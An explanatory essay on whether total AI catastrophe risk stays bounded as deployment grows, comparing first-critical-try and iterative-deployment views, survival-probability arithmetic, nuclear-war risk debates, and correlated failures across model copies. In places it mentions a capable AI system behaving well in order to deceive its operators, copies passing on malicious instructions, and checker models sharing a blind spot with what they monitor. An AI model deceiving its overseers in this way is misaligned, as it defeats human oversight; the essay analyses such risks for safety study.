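# Growing AI deployment and falling risk per deployment: can learning keep total catastrophe risk bounded?

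## What is being compared when growing AI use is set against falling risk per use?

The total risk from a technology depends on how often people use it and how dangerous each use is. Often, use grows while each use becomes safer, because engineers learn from accidents. The problem is harder for artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers expect that a sufficiently capable system could cause an accident that leaves nobody alive, or nobody in control, to learn from it. If they are right, each use of such a system carries some probability of that accident, perhaps a very small one. Total risk then depends on whether developers can reduce the probability per use faster than the number of uses grows.

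Behind this question lies an older dispute over how far the developers of advanced AI can learn by trial and error.

### The first critical try and iterative deployment

The best-known statement of the pessimistic position is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of human extinction from AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches people at practically all mental work, and alignment is getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky holds that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough that it would kill everybody if it were misaligned.

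He accepts that people can learn a lot beforehand from weaker systems, whose failures they survive, and he thinks that with unlimited retries researchers would work out within a hundred years which ideas are sound. But developers can train and correct a system only at a capability level where its mistakes are harmless, and he worries about whether its good behaviour will persist at a level where they are harmful. Some problems may also stay hidden until late. For example, a system can behave well in order to deceive its operators only once it is capable enough to think of doing so.

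Yudkowsky returned to the point in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). One of its engineering examples is the Mars Observer, a probe NASA launched in 1992. NASA had flown earlier probes, could test components in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics, but it lost contact with the craft after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess afterwards was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines over eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth could not faithfully reproduce those eleven months, and NASA's earlier learning was not enough to prevent the loss.

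OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, instead emphasises learning from each release. According to its *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, the company once expected AGI to arrive at a single discontinuous moment, and for that reason it at first withheld GPT-2, an early text generator. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI reasons that if progress is continuous, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one. It therefore practises "iterative deployment", in which it releases a system, studies how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote in *Our principles* in April 2026 that this strategy was "one of the most important things we've figured out", and OpenAI's *Ten years* describes it as the industry standard.

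In its 2025 post, OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and it foresees confining some systems to trusted users or controlled settings. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman go further and argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to the burden of proof in the 2025 post, which he said tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

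The two positions conflict less than their supporters' quarrel suggests. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) points out that any existential risk, by definition, leaves no chance to learn from the failure itself, and that this alone is no reason to worry. A sip from a water bottle is also a critical try, because the water could be poisoned. How much to worry depends on how likely failure is, and people have sometimes made it unlikely enough before the first attempt. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing, which engineers achieved by practising in lower-stakes settings that resembled the real one closely enough.

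The moon landing succeeded and the Mars Observer failed after broadly similar preparation. We can't learn from either case how closely today's AI systems resemble the dangerous ones. In the discussion beneath Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, readers collected earlier replies to him. In one, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects a lot of useful feedback from experiments. In another, Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it. One commenter concluded that the real disagreement must be quantitative, about how much of what people learn on weaker systems transfers to stronger ones. That seems right, since Yudkowsky grants that there is learning and OpenAI grants that the lessons may not carry over. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky's book with MIRI's president Nate Soares likewise listed what happens before the first superhuman system among the questions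 the book leaves unsettled.

### Why many tries are also many chances to fail

If OpenAI is right that dangerous capability arrives in small steps, and developers learn something at each one, then they face a long series of smaller dangers instead of a single large one. As Carlsmith puts it, a failure that must never happen has to be avoided on the first try "and the second, the third, etc". Developers who get through one critical try may also go on to build something more powerful. Meanwhile, other developers catch up. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leader could destroy the world, five more actors could too.

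A reader commenting on *Irretrievability* concludes from the arithmetic that people who want a catastrophe never to happen have two options. They can learn so fast that the chances from all future tries add up to a finite total (a convergent sum, as opposed to a divergent one, which grows without limit), or they can stop after a finite number of tries. The comment is short and informal, but it identifies a tradeoff that both sides of the dispute tend to overlook. Each release that teaches developers something also carries some chance of the outcome they are trying to avoid.

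### Catastrophe, deployment, exposure and hazard

To weigh the lessons against the chances one needs a few terms, most of them borrowed from the statistics of survival and equipment failure.

A *catastrophe* is an event after which society cannot recover and try again, such as human extinction. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a narrower case, an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A fatal crash or a ruinous cyberattack is not a catastrophe in this sense, because society survives it and developers can learn from it and change their methods.

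A *deployment* is one use of an AI system that could go catastrophically wrong. One use can mean the release of a model, one running copy of it, or a single task, and a risk figure is hard to interpret without knowing which is meant. If a release leads to a billion tasks, a risk of one in a thousand per release is the same total risk as one in a trillion per task. *Exposure* is the number of deployments, either per year or in total so far.

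The *hazard per deployment* is the probability that one deployment causes a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The *hazard rate* is the probability of a catastrophe per unit of calendar time, under the same condition. It is roughly the exposure (the number of deployments in that time) multiplied by the hazard per deployment. For example, a million deployments a month, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, give a hazard rate of about one in a thousand per month.

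Adding up all the hazards over a period gives the *cumulative hazard*, written H. It is not itself a probability and can exceed 1.

### The survival formula

To survive a series of deployments, society has to survive each of them in turn. If the hazards of n deployments are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the probability of coming through them all is the product

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

This is exact, because each hazard is already conditional on there having been no catastrophe before it. When the hazards are small, a simpler expression comes very close. For small p, 1 − p is nearly equal to e^(−p), where e is the constant 2.718…, and multiplying powers of e amounts to adding their exponents. The product therefore becomes

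probability of survival ≈ e^(−H),

and the probability of catastrophe is about 1 − e^(−H). Gan gives an example in calendar time. A hazard of 0.01 a month, kept up for a year, makes a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent, slightly less than the 12 percent that simple addition would suggest. The formula also runs backwards: a 75 percent probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.386.

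If each deployment carries a hazard of one in a million, a million independent deployments have a cumulative hazard of 1. The probability of surviving all of them is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent. With a hundred thousand deployments the chance would be 9.5 percent, and with three million it would be 95 percent. These figures assume that deployments fail independently, which may not hold, because copies of one model share its flaws and may fail together or not at all.

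The approximation breaks down when a single hazard is large, which is the case Yudkowsky has in mind. If one deployment in the series has a hazard of 90 percent, the product cannot exceed 10 percent, however safe the other million are. The first-critical-try position is that one factor in the product will be close to zero. Believers in iterative deployment expect every factor to be close to one, so the problem for them is the large number of factors.

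Now suppose the hazard per deployment falls as use grows. In the first year there are 100,000 deployments, each with a hazard of one in ten million, so the hazard for the year is 0.01, or about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. In the second year use grows tenfold, to a million deployments, and developers cut the hazard per deployment tenfold, to one in a hundred million. Each deployment is then ten times safer, but the hazard for the year is still 0.01. The table below extends this invented example to seven years, with use growing tenfold every year and the hazard per deployment falling at three different speeds.

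| Yearly fall in hazard per deployment | Hazard for year 1 | Hazard for year 7 | Chance of catastrophe within 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 0.01 | 0.64 | 72% |
| Tenfold | 0.01 | 0.01 | 7% |
| Twentyfold | 0.01 | 0.00016 | 2% |

In the fivefold row, each deployment in the seventh year is more than 15,000 times safer than in the first, yet catastrophe has become more likely than not by then. Risk also builds up in the tenfold row, though more slowly. A steady hazard of 0.01 a year reaches a cumulative hazard of 1 after a century, which means a 63 percent chance of catastrophe, as in the earlier example.

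### What the answer depends on

Which row of such a table resembles the world depends on how fast exposure grows, how fast learning happens, and how the systems' capabilities change.

Exposure growth is the easiest quantity to define, though the numbers of releases, copies and tasks can grow at very different rates. Learning includes everything that lowers the hazard per deployment, from repairs after an incident to research not prompted by any accident.

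AI differs from a technology that stays the same while people get better at using it, because AI's capabilities also change. Deployments in successive years may involve different systems, and a more capable system can cause dangers that its predecessor could not. OpenAI's 2026 principles, as quoted by Euronews (2026), describe society having to contend with "each successive level of AI capability". The fall in hazard in the table is therefore a net figure, the reduction from learning minus any increase from new capability. It could be negative if new capability adds more hazard than learning removes.

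Gan's model separates these influences. It has a *state hazard*, the danger from each month of running AI at a given capability, and a *step hazard*, the danger from each increase in capability. If developers slow down, they spread the same increases over more months, which adds state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged. A growing stock of safety knowledge lowers both. In Gan's scenario, a regulator sets a ceiling on the monthly hazard, close to the cap of 1 percent per company that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offers as an example. Without any safety knowledge, the most capable model in the scenario would have a monthly hazard about 57 times that ceiling. Researchers would have to halve the hazard 5.8 times to comply, which would take at least 17.2 months even if a developer devoted all its computing power to safety research. At full speed, the developer reaches that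 model in 18 months, with only 5 percent of its computing power going to safety.

Gan fitted these figures to the AI Futures Project's judgments, so they illustrate the race rather than measure it. The whole calculation depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which he notes nobody has measured in units of hazard.

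## When do repeated small risks add up to near-certain catastrophe, and when do they not?

Long before anyone applied this arithmetic to AI, people argued over it in the debate about nuclear war. The repeated trial there is a year in which rival states hold nuclear weapons, and the dispute was over whether enough such years must end in war. (Society might survive a limited nuclear war and change course, so not every nuclear war is a catastrophe in the strict sense. The sums are the same for any event that people want never to happen.)

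### "A mathematical certainty"

C. P. Snow, a British novelist and scientist, warned in 1960 that nuclear war within ten years was "a mathematical certainty". The political scientist Joseph Nye recalled the prediction in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) and acknowledged that Snow may have exaggerated. Campaigners against the arms build-up were still using the phrase in the 1980s.

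The reasoning assumes only that the yearly probability of war does not fall. If it stays at p, the probability of getting through n years without a war is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, for any p above zero. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* states that a very low yearly likelihood leads to near certainty over enough years if it is "nondecreasing".

How long it takes for catastrophe to become nearly certain depends on the yearly risk p. Ten coin flips have a 99.9 percent chance of producing at least one head, so Snow's near-certainty within ten years would require a yearly risk of about one half. Nye mentions a much lower risk, a 1 percent chance of war per forty years, and mistakenly says it becomes 99 percent after 8,000 years. That span contains 200 forty-year periods, and 0.99^200 is about 0.13, so the chance is about 87 percent. It reaches 99 percent only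 after about 18,000 years.

Published estimates of the real risk of nuclear war lie between these extremes. Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, puts it on the order of 1 percent a year, which gives a child born today a 57 percent chance of seeing a nuclear war within a lifetime of 85 years. He reached this figure by ruling out 10 percent and 0.1 percent. At 10 percent a year, people should have expected about six wars in the past sixty years, and the chance of seeing none would have been one in four hundred. At 0.1 percent a year, people could expect to go a thousand years without a nuclear war, despite ten to twenty crises like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Hellman finds that implausible because he thinks each such crisis carries a risk of more than 10 percent.

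The physicist David Gross is more pessimistic. In Scientific American's *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a ‘theory of everything’* (2026), he estimated the risk of nuclear war at 2 percent a year and said his children's mean lifetime might therefore be about 35 years. That figure is the half-life, the time after which the chance of war reaches one half, while the mean waiting time is 50 years. Gross used the correct term, "half-life of humanity", in a lecture quoted in Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war*. He would be content to reduce the risk to 0.1 percent a year, which he says would give us a few hundred years. If the risk then stayed at 0.1 percent, the half-life would be about 690 years, so the reduction would only delay war.

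In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compares a risk of 1 percent a year to playing Russian roulette about once every fifteen years. He writes that unless the players change their approach, the gun will eventually go off.

### Garwin's shrinking risk

Hellman's "unless" allows for an exception, and the physicist Richard Garwin, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, had already put numbers on it in *Is There A Way Out?*, a 1985 forum in Harper's. The moderator, Thomas Powers, had said that if the enmity between the United States and the Soviet Union lasted long enough, they would eventually have the war they were preparing for. Garwin did not think war was inevitable. If the probability of nuclear war is 1 percent this year, and people reduce it each year to 80 percent of what it was the year before, he said, the probability of nuclear war for all time is 5 percent.

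The yearly hazards in his example are 0.01, 0.008, 0.0064 and so on forever. If their total is S, multiplying every term by 0.8 gives the same list without its first entry, so 0.8 × S = S − 0.01, and S is 0.05. The survival formula converts this cumulative hazard into a 4.9 percent probability of catastrophe. About half of the hazard falls in the first three years and almost 90 percent in the first ten. After fifty years, the yearly risk is about one in seven million.

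If the hazard is p in the first year and shrinks to a fraction r of itself each year after, the yearly hazards add up to p/(1 − r). The table uses Garwin's first-year hazard and varies r.

| Each year's risk, as a share of the year before | Cumulative hazard for all time | Probability that war ever happens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 2% |
| 80% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 99% | 1.00 | 63% |
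| 100% | no limit | 100% |

Garwin called 5 percent "not bad" because nobody had proposed anything that could change the deterrent relationship within fifteen or twenty years. At a constant 1 percent a year, the chance of war would already have reached 18 percent after twenty years.

*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) generalised the example. It proved that if the yearly risk falls by a constant factor, the eventual probability of war stays below 1, whatever the starting probability. Its numerical calculations showed how much the eventual probability depends on that factor. It also proved that the eventual probability goes to 1 if the risk does not fall, or if the proportion by which it is reduced shrinks at a constant rate.

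That last result is less obvious, because in such a world the risk falls every year. Suppose people cut Garwin's 1 percent annual risk by 20 percent the first year, 16 percent the next, then 12.8 percent, with each cut four-fifths the size of the one before. Because the cuts shrink so quickly, the risk levels off at about 0.35 percent a year instead of approaching zero, and war becomes more likely than not after roughly 190 years.

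Robert Johansen, another speaker at the Harper's forum, gave a reason to doubt that anyone could go on cutting the risk of nuclear war by a fifth every year. He argued that deterrence must have some probability of failing in the long run, because a threat that could never be carried out would not deter anybody. If he was right, the yearly risk has a minimum above zero for as long as states rely on deterrence, and if they always do, the yearly risks add up without limit. Garwin would presumably have replied with the programme he set out at the same forum, in which each side would shrink its arsenal to about a thousand warheads and stop threatening the other's missiles. That might greatly reduce the minimum risk, but it would not eliminate it.

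The risk also does not seem to have fallen on his schedule. A yearly risk of 1 percent in 1985, cut by a fifth every year since, would have reached about one in a million by 2026. Gross's estimate for 2026 is nearly 19,000 times higher. This is one physicist's judgment, but even if it is a hundred times too high, the cuts either stopped early or reversed.

### Loaded dice

Nye quotes Garwin's calculation with approval, but in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* he disputes Snow's assumption that the risks are independent. He argues that coin tosses don't affect one another, whereas human interactions "are more like loaded dice" because one throw can change the odds on the next. He thinks war was less likely in 1963 because it had been so likely in 1962, and leaders had learned from the Cuban missile crisis or been terrified by it. He thinks only a purely accidental war might fit the coin model, and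 even that could stay limited and prompt people to make a larger war less likely.

The survival formula can accommodate all of this, because each year's hazard is already conditional on survival so far, whether or not the years influence one another. Nye's objection does rule out the shortcut of taking this year's risk, p, and raising (1 − p) to the power of 8,000. The later values of p have to be estimated some other way, and Nye concedes that nobody knows them.

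The yearly odds may also be higher. Hellman judged that Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised the risk from the equivalent of one round of Russian roulette every fifteen years to one for every year of the war. A scare that teaches people something once is also not enough to change the eventual outcome. If a crisis frightened governments into permanently halving the yearly risk, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the time until a catastrophe was as likely as not to have happened would rise from 69 years to 138, but the yearly risks would still add up without limit. The total stays finite only if the yearly risk keeps falling, through new lessons or the continuing effect of old ones. Nye therefore gives a good reason to doubt that catastrophe is certain, but doesn't show that the total risk is small.

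Uneven risk over time makes little difference by itself, because the probability of survival depends on the sum of the hazards and not on their order. Hellman estimates that the worst month of the Cuban crisis contained more than 10 percent of all the nuclear risk in the 66 years from 1955, though it was only 0.13 percent of the time. He still uses a constant yearly rate for the future, because nobody can tell when the next such month will come. An average rate works as long as it doesn't drift, but Garwin and Nye both raised the possibility that it does.

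### The rule for endless sums

A standard result about infinite products covers all these cases. If every hazard is below 1, the probability of surviving forever is positive exactly when the sum of the hazards is finite.

One half of the proof uses the fact that 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p). Multiplying this inequality over all the risks shows that the probability of survival is at most e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard. If H grows without limit, e^(−H) shrinks to zero, and so does the probability of survival.

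Now suppose the sum is finite. Then, after some point, the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of catastrophe after that point is also below one half. Only finitely many deployments come before that point, and each leaves some chance of survival, so the chance of surviving all of them is above zero. Multiplying this by the chance of surviving the remaining deployments, which is more than one half, gives an overall chance of survival above zero. The proviso about single hazards is needed because one deployment that is certain to end in catastrophe would make the product zero.

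War is therefore not inevitable even if the yearly risk never reaches zero. Nye repeats the abolitionists' argument that halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero, which is true. But the risks of all future years would then add up to the present year's risk. Starting from 1 percent, the total for all time would be 2 percent.

Risk does have to approach zero fast enough, though, for its sum over the years to stay bounded. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent in the first year, a half of 1 percent in the second, a third of 1 percent in the third, and so on. It eventually falls below any given level. Yet years 3 and 4 together add more than half a percentage point to the sum, because each adds at least a quarter of a point. Years 5 to 8 add more than another half point, and so do years 9 to 16. Each block is twice as long as the one before and also adds more than half a point, so the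 total grows without limit.

### When the number of deployments grows

In the nuclear debate the trials arrive at a steady pace of one a year, whereas AI deployments multiply.

Let N be the cumulative number of deployments, and let it grow exponentially at a rate g, so that new deployments arrive at a rate of gN per year. (If N grows tenfold a year, g is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3.) Let the hazard per deployment fall as experience accumulates, according to

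hazard per deployment = a × N^(−b).

Here a is the hazard at the start, when N is 1, and b is the *learning exponent*. Each doubling of cumulative exposure cuts the hazard per deployment by 29 percent if b = 0.5, by 50 percent if b = 1, and by 65 percent if b = 1.5.

Multiplying the two gives the hazard rate:

hazard rate = gN × aN^(−b) = a × g × N^(1−b).

Whether the yearly hazard rises or falls as N grows depends on the exponent 1 − b. If b is less than 1, the exponent is positive and the yearly hazard rises, even though each deployment is safer than the last. If b equals 1, growth and learning cancel and the yearly hazard stays at a × g. If b is greater than 1, the yearly hazard falls.

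Adding up the hazards from the first deployment to the Nth (strictly, integrating over N) gives the cumulative hazard,

H = a × (N^(1−b) − 1) / (1 − b),

or H = a × ln N when b is exactly 1. As N increases without end, H does too, unless b is greater than 1. In that case it never exceeds a/(b − 1).

The condition b > 1 is equivalent to a *halving test*, which requires the hazard per deployment to more than halve with each doubling of cumulative exposure. Each doubling brings twice as many new deployments as the last. For example, going from 1,000 deployments to 2,000 takes 1,000 new ones, and going from 2,000 to 4,000 takes 2,000. If the hazard per deployment exactly halves each time, every doubling adds the same amount of risk, and the total grows without limit. If the hazard more than halves, each doubling adds a fixed fraction of what the previous one added, and the total is finite for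 the same reason that Garwin's is.

This is Garwin's sum with growth in use added. If use doubled in a year, developers would have to cut the hazard per deployment to 40 percent of the previous year's level to bring the yearly risk down to 80 percent of the previous year's. If use grew tenfold, they would have to cut the hazard per deployment to 8 percent.

The growth rate g appears in the hazard rate but not in the cumulative hazard, because the model assumes that people learn from use. Faster growth therefore brings both the dangers and the lessons forward without changing the eventual total. If safety came only from research that proceeded at its own pace, faster growth would add deployments without adding lessons. To keep the cumulative hazard bounded, the hazard per deployment would then have to fall faster each year than use grew.

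### A worked case

The table shows the chance that a catastrophe has happened by a given point, for three values of the learning exponent. The starting hazard is a = 0.01, and cumulative deployments start at N = 1 and grow tenfold a year.

| Time | Cumulative deployments | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 4% | 2% | 1.4% |
| 3 years | 1,000 | 46% | 7% | 1.9% |
| 10 years | 10 billion | practically 100% | 21% | 2.0% |
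| 30 years | 10^30 | practically 100% | 50% | 2.0% |
| No end | no limit | 100% | 100% | 2.0% |

With b = 0.5, the chance of catastrophe reaches one half after about 1,270 deployments, or 3.1 years. By then a new deployment is about 36 times safer than the first, but the yearly hazard has risen from 0.02 to 0.8.

The case b = 1 is especially relevant because finding and fixing faults one at a time tends towards it. The hazard stays at 0.023 a year, and the chance of catastrophe reaches one half after about 10^30 deployments, which takes 30 years at this rate of growth. If deployments only doubled each year, reaching one half would take a century.

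With b = 1.5, the total risk never exceeds about 2 percent, and more than two-thirds of it falls in the first year. The smooth formula is slightly inaccurate at the start. Adding up the risk from each deployment, including the first, gives 2.6 percent.

### Large finite totals and slow infinite ones

Risk can pass the halving test and still make catastrophe likely, because a sum can converge and still be large. In the same example with b = 1.1, which passes the test, the total hazard is 0.01/0.1, or 0.1, and the chance of catastrophe is about 10 percent. With b = 1.01, which also passes, the chance is 63 percent. The total also depends on the starting hazard, a. If a were 0.5 instead of 0.01, b = 1.5 would give a total hazard of 1, and again a 63 percent chance. A single dangerous deployment of the kind Yudkowsky fears adds only one finite term to the sum, so it doesn't affect whether the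 sum converges.

Small differences in b around 1 barely change the chance of catastrophe for a long time. After ten years of tenfold growth, the chance is 23 percent with b = 0.99, 21 percent with b = 1 and 19 percent with b = 1.01, even though catastrophe is eventually certain in the first two cases and not in the third.

Even when the sum of the risks diverges, the chance of catastrophe can stay small for a very long time. If b is still 1 but the initial hazard is one in a million, catastrophe is certain eventually, but even with deployments growing tenfold every year, its probability reaches one half only after about 300,000 years. Such growth could not last that long, because after eighty years there would be as many deployments as atoms in the observable universe. The chance of catastrophe by then would be about 0.02 percent. The sum also diverges under the "time of perils" hypothesis,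 which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Its supporters can reasonably answer that a risk of one in a million a year has a half-life of almost 700,000 years.

A small starting hazard gives much less protection when b is well below 1. Suppose b = 0.5, growth is tenfold, and the first deployment has a hazard of one in a billion, ten million times smaller than in the worked case. The chance of catastrophe then reaches one half after 17 years instead of three.

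Slower growth in deployment can delay catastrophe when learning is too slow to keep the total risk bounded. In the same example, suppose growth stops after 15 years, when there have been 10^15 deployments in total, and each later year adds another 10^15. The chance that a catastrophe has occurred by the end of year 15 is 6 percent. If growth continued, that chance would reach 50 percent about two years later. With deployments held at 10^15 per year, it takes about 120 years, because the hazard per deployment keeps falling while the number of deployments per year stays constant. The learning exponent is still 0.5, so the sum of the hazards still diverges and catastrophe still becomes nearly certain eventually.

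## Do more copies, longer tasks and more developers each add a separate chance of catastrophe?

In the calculations so far, each deployment adds a separate chance of catastrophe. AI use grows because companies run more copies of their models and give each copy longer tasks, and because more developers and users gain access to capable systems. Doubling any one of these doesn't necessarily double the risk, because one failure can depend on another.

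### Copies that share a flaw

A company can run a million copies of one model at once. All the copies have the same weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine the model's behaviour, so a dangerous flaw in the weights is present in every copy.

Suppose a model is about to perform a million tasks, and on average each has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a catastrophe. If the tasks fail independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 percent, as before.

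The same average could also arise if there is a 1 percent chance that the model has a flaw that would set off a catastrophe once in 10,000 tasks, and the model is otherwise harmless. (One percent of one in 10,000 is one in a million.) Over a million tasks, a flawed model would be practically certain to cause a catastrophe, since the flaw would be expected to trigger about a hundred times. The total chance of catastrophe is therefore about 1 percent, the chance that the model has the flaw.

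Or there might be a one-in-a-million chance that the model has a flaw that triggers on every task. Then all the risk falls on the first task. If the model completes that task safely, it doesn't have the flaw, so the total chance of catastrophe stays at one in a million however long people use it.

| How the model can fail | Chance of catastrophe in 1,000 tasks | In 1 million tasks | In 100 million tasks |
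|---|---|---|---|
| Independently in each task | 0.1% | 63% | practically 100% |
| 1% chance of a flaw that triggers once in 10,000 tasks | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| One-in-a-million chance of a flaw that always triggers | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

Over the first thousand tasks, the occasional flaw is about as dangerous as independent failures. Their total risks differ once there have been enough tasks to expose the flaw. After that, more use adds almost no risk from the flaw, because a long run without a catastrophe makes it less likely that the flaw exists. But a flaw that triggered only once in ten billion tasks would go on adding risk for much longer.

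In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a historical case of a flaw that would always trigger. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first nuclear test confirmed this in 1945. If the calculations had been wrong, that test would have ended life on Earth. Since they were right, later explosions added no risk of this kind. The scientists' confidence in such calculations was not always justified, though. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, they predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom thinks people were lucky that the error was in this calculation and not in the earlier one.

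There is some evidence that copies of an AI model fail together. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, runs the same model several times on the same task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of these runs by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian. In 83 percent of cases, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If failures were independent, this would have happened in only about 60 percent of cases. These were ordinary failures at identical tasks, some of which were presumably too hard for the model. The outcomes probably match less often when copies work on different tasks.

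To the extent that flaws are shared, total risk depends more on the number of distinct models than on the number of uses. If a hundred models each had a separate 1 percent chance of the occasional flaw, and each performed a million tasks, the total chance of catastrophe would again be 63 percent, the figure a single model would reach if its failures were independent. The halving test then applies to releases, which increase in number much more slowly than tasks. However, there are also fewer releases to learn from, and a hazard of 1 percent per release is already large. Successive models may also inherit flaws from the same data and training methods, in which case their risks are not fully independent.

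### When copies make things worse

Shared flaws lower the total risk in these examples because a single failing copy is enough for a catastrophe, so further failures make no difference. If a catastrophe requires many copies to fail together, shared flaws raise the total risk.

For example, suppose a million copies are running at once, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing, and a catastrophe happens only if at least ten fail at the same moment. If failures are independent, about one copy fails on average, and the chance that ten or more fail is about one in nine million. Now suppose instead that the model has a 1 percent chance of a flaw that makes each copy fail with a probability of one in 10,000, and that copies never fail without the flaw. Each copy's average chance of failing is still one in a million. But if the flaw exists, about a hundred copies fail together, so the chance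 of catastrophe is about 1 percent, some 90,000 times higher than with independent failures.

Copies that exchange messages can also pass on a mistake or a malicious instruction, so that one failure makes the next more likely. Failures can also be linked when developers use one copy to check the work of another. A checker that independently missed one dangerous action in a hundred would cut the hazard a hundredfold, but it would not cut it at all if it had the same blind spot as the copy it was checking.

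Businesses that share a supplier already face a version of this problem. On 13 November 2026, attackers breached KARTE, an information service run by the Japanese company Plaid. The resulting data breaches affected about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company had kept its data separately, the attackers would have had to break in many more times to affect as many.

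### Does a longer task carry more risk?

A longer task contains more steps at which something can go wrong. If each step adds the same hazard, exposure should be measured in hours of work instead of number of tasks, and ten one-hour tasks carry as much risk as one ten-hour task.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found this pattern in the ordinary failures of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. METR had given agents 170 tasks, many in software engineering, and measured how long people needed for each. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would take. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and it has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with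 a 50 percent chance of completing one task has a 25 percent chance of completing a task twice as long.

On this model, the tasks that an agent completes 80 percent of the time should be about 32 percent as long as those it completes half the time. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in METR's data, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 25 percent. Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. He suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the task, and that the agents of the time were bad at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half. If their hazard was constant, they should have succeeded at only about 6 percent of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20 percent.

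Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve, called a Weibull curve, to METR's data. The hazard accumulated by time t on this curve is proportional to t^k, so the hazard rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, an agent that completes half of its one-day tasks would complete about 35 percent of its two-day tasks, rather than the 25 percent expected if the hazard rate were constant. Taken at face value, that makes one long task less risky than two tasks of half the length.

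The success curve cannot support that conclusion by itself, because it combines tasks of different difficulty. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao worked it out mathematically in November 2026. Suppose that half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 10 percent a minute and the other half a constant hazard of 1 percent. At the start, the average is 5.5 percent. After thirty minutes, almost all attempts at the hard tasks have failed, so most of the remaining attempts are at easy ones and the average has fallen to about 1.6 percent. Agents therefore look more reliable the longer they work, even though the hazard of each task has stayed the same.

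Zhao showed that repeated runs can help, because if an agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others of the same length, much of the variation comes from the tasks. He applied this idea to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For five leading models in the earlier of METR's two data releases, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard. In the later release, the result depended on whether METR had timed people doing the tasks or estimated the times. These results all rest on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Even a rising hazard might mean only that long tasks are harder for agents than the human times suggest. To find out, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

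So nobody yet knows whether a ten-hour task has more or less than ten times the failure risk of a one-hour task. The uncertainty is greater for catastrophe, because ordinary task failure is only an analogy for it. An agent usually fails by writing a program that doesn't work, which harms nobody, and an agent could carry out a harmful plan without failing at any step. METR's tasks also involved no interaction with other agents, and a computer could score them.

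The failure rates measured on tasks are also too far from the probability of a catastrophe to extrapolate from one to the other. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve and METR's own fit the data about equally well, yet differ twentyfold on the length of task that an agent completes 99 percent of the time. At a failure chance of one in a million, the choice of curve matters even more, and the results are no use for estimating catastrophe risk. If an agent completes half of its one-hour tasks, a constant hazard implies that it could work for about five thousandths of a second before its chance of failure reached one in a million. The Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies less than a millionth of a second.

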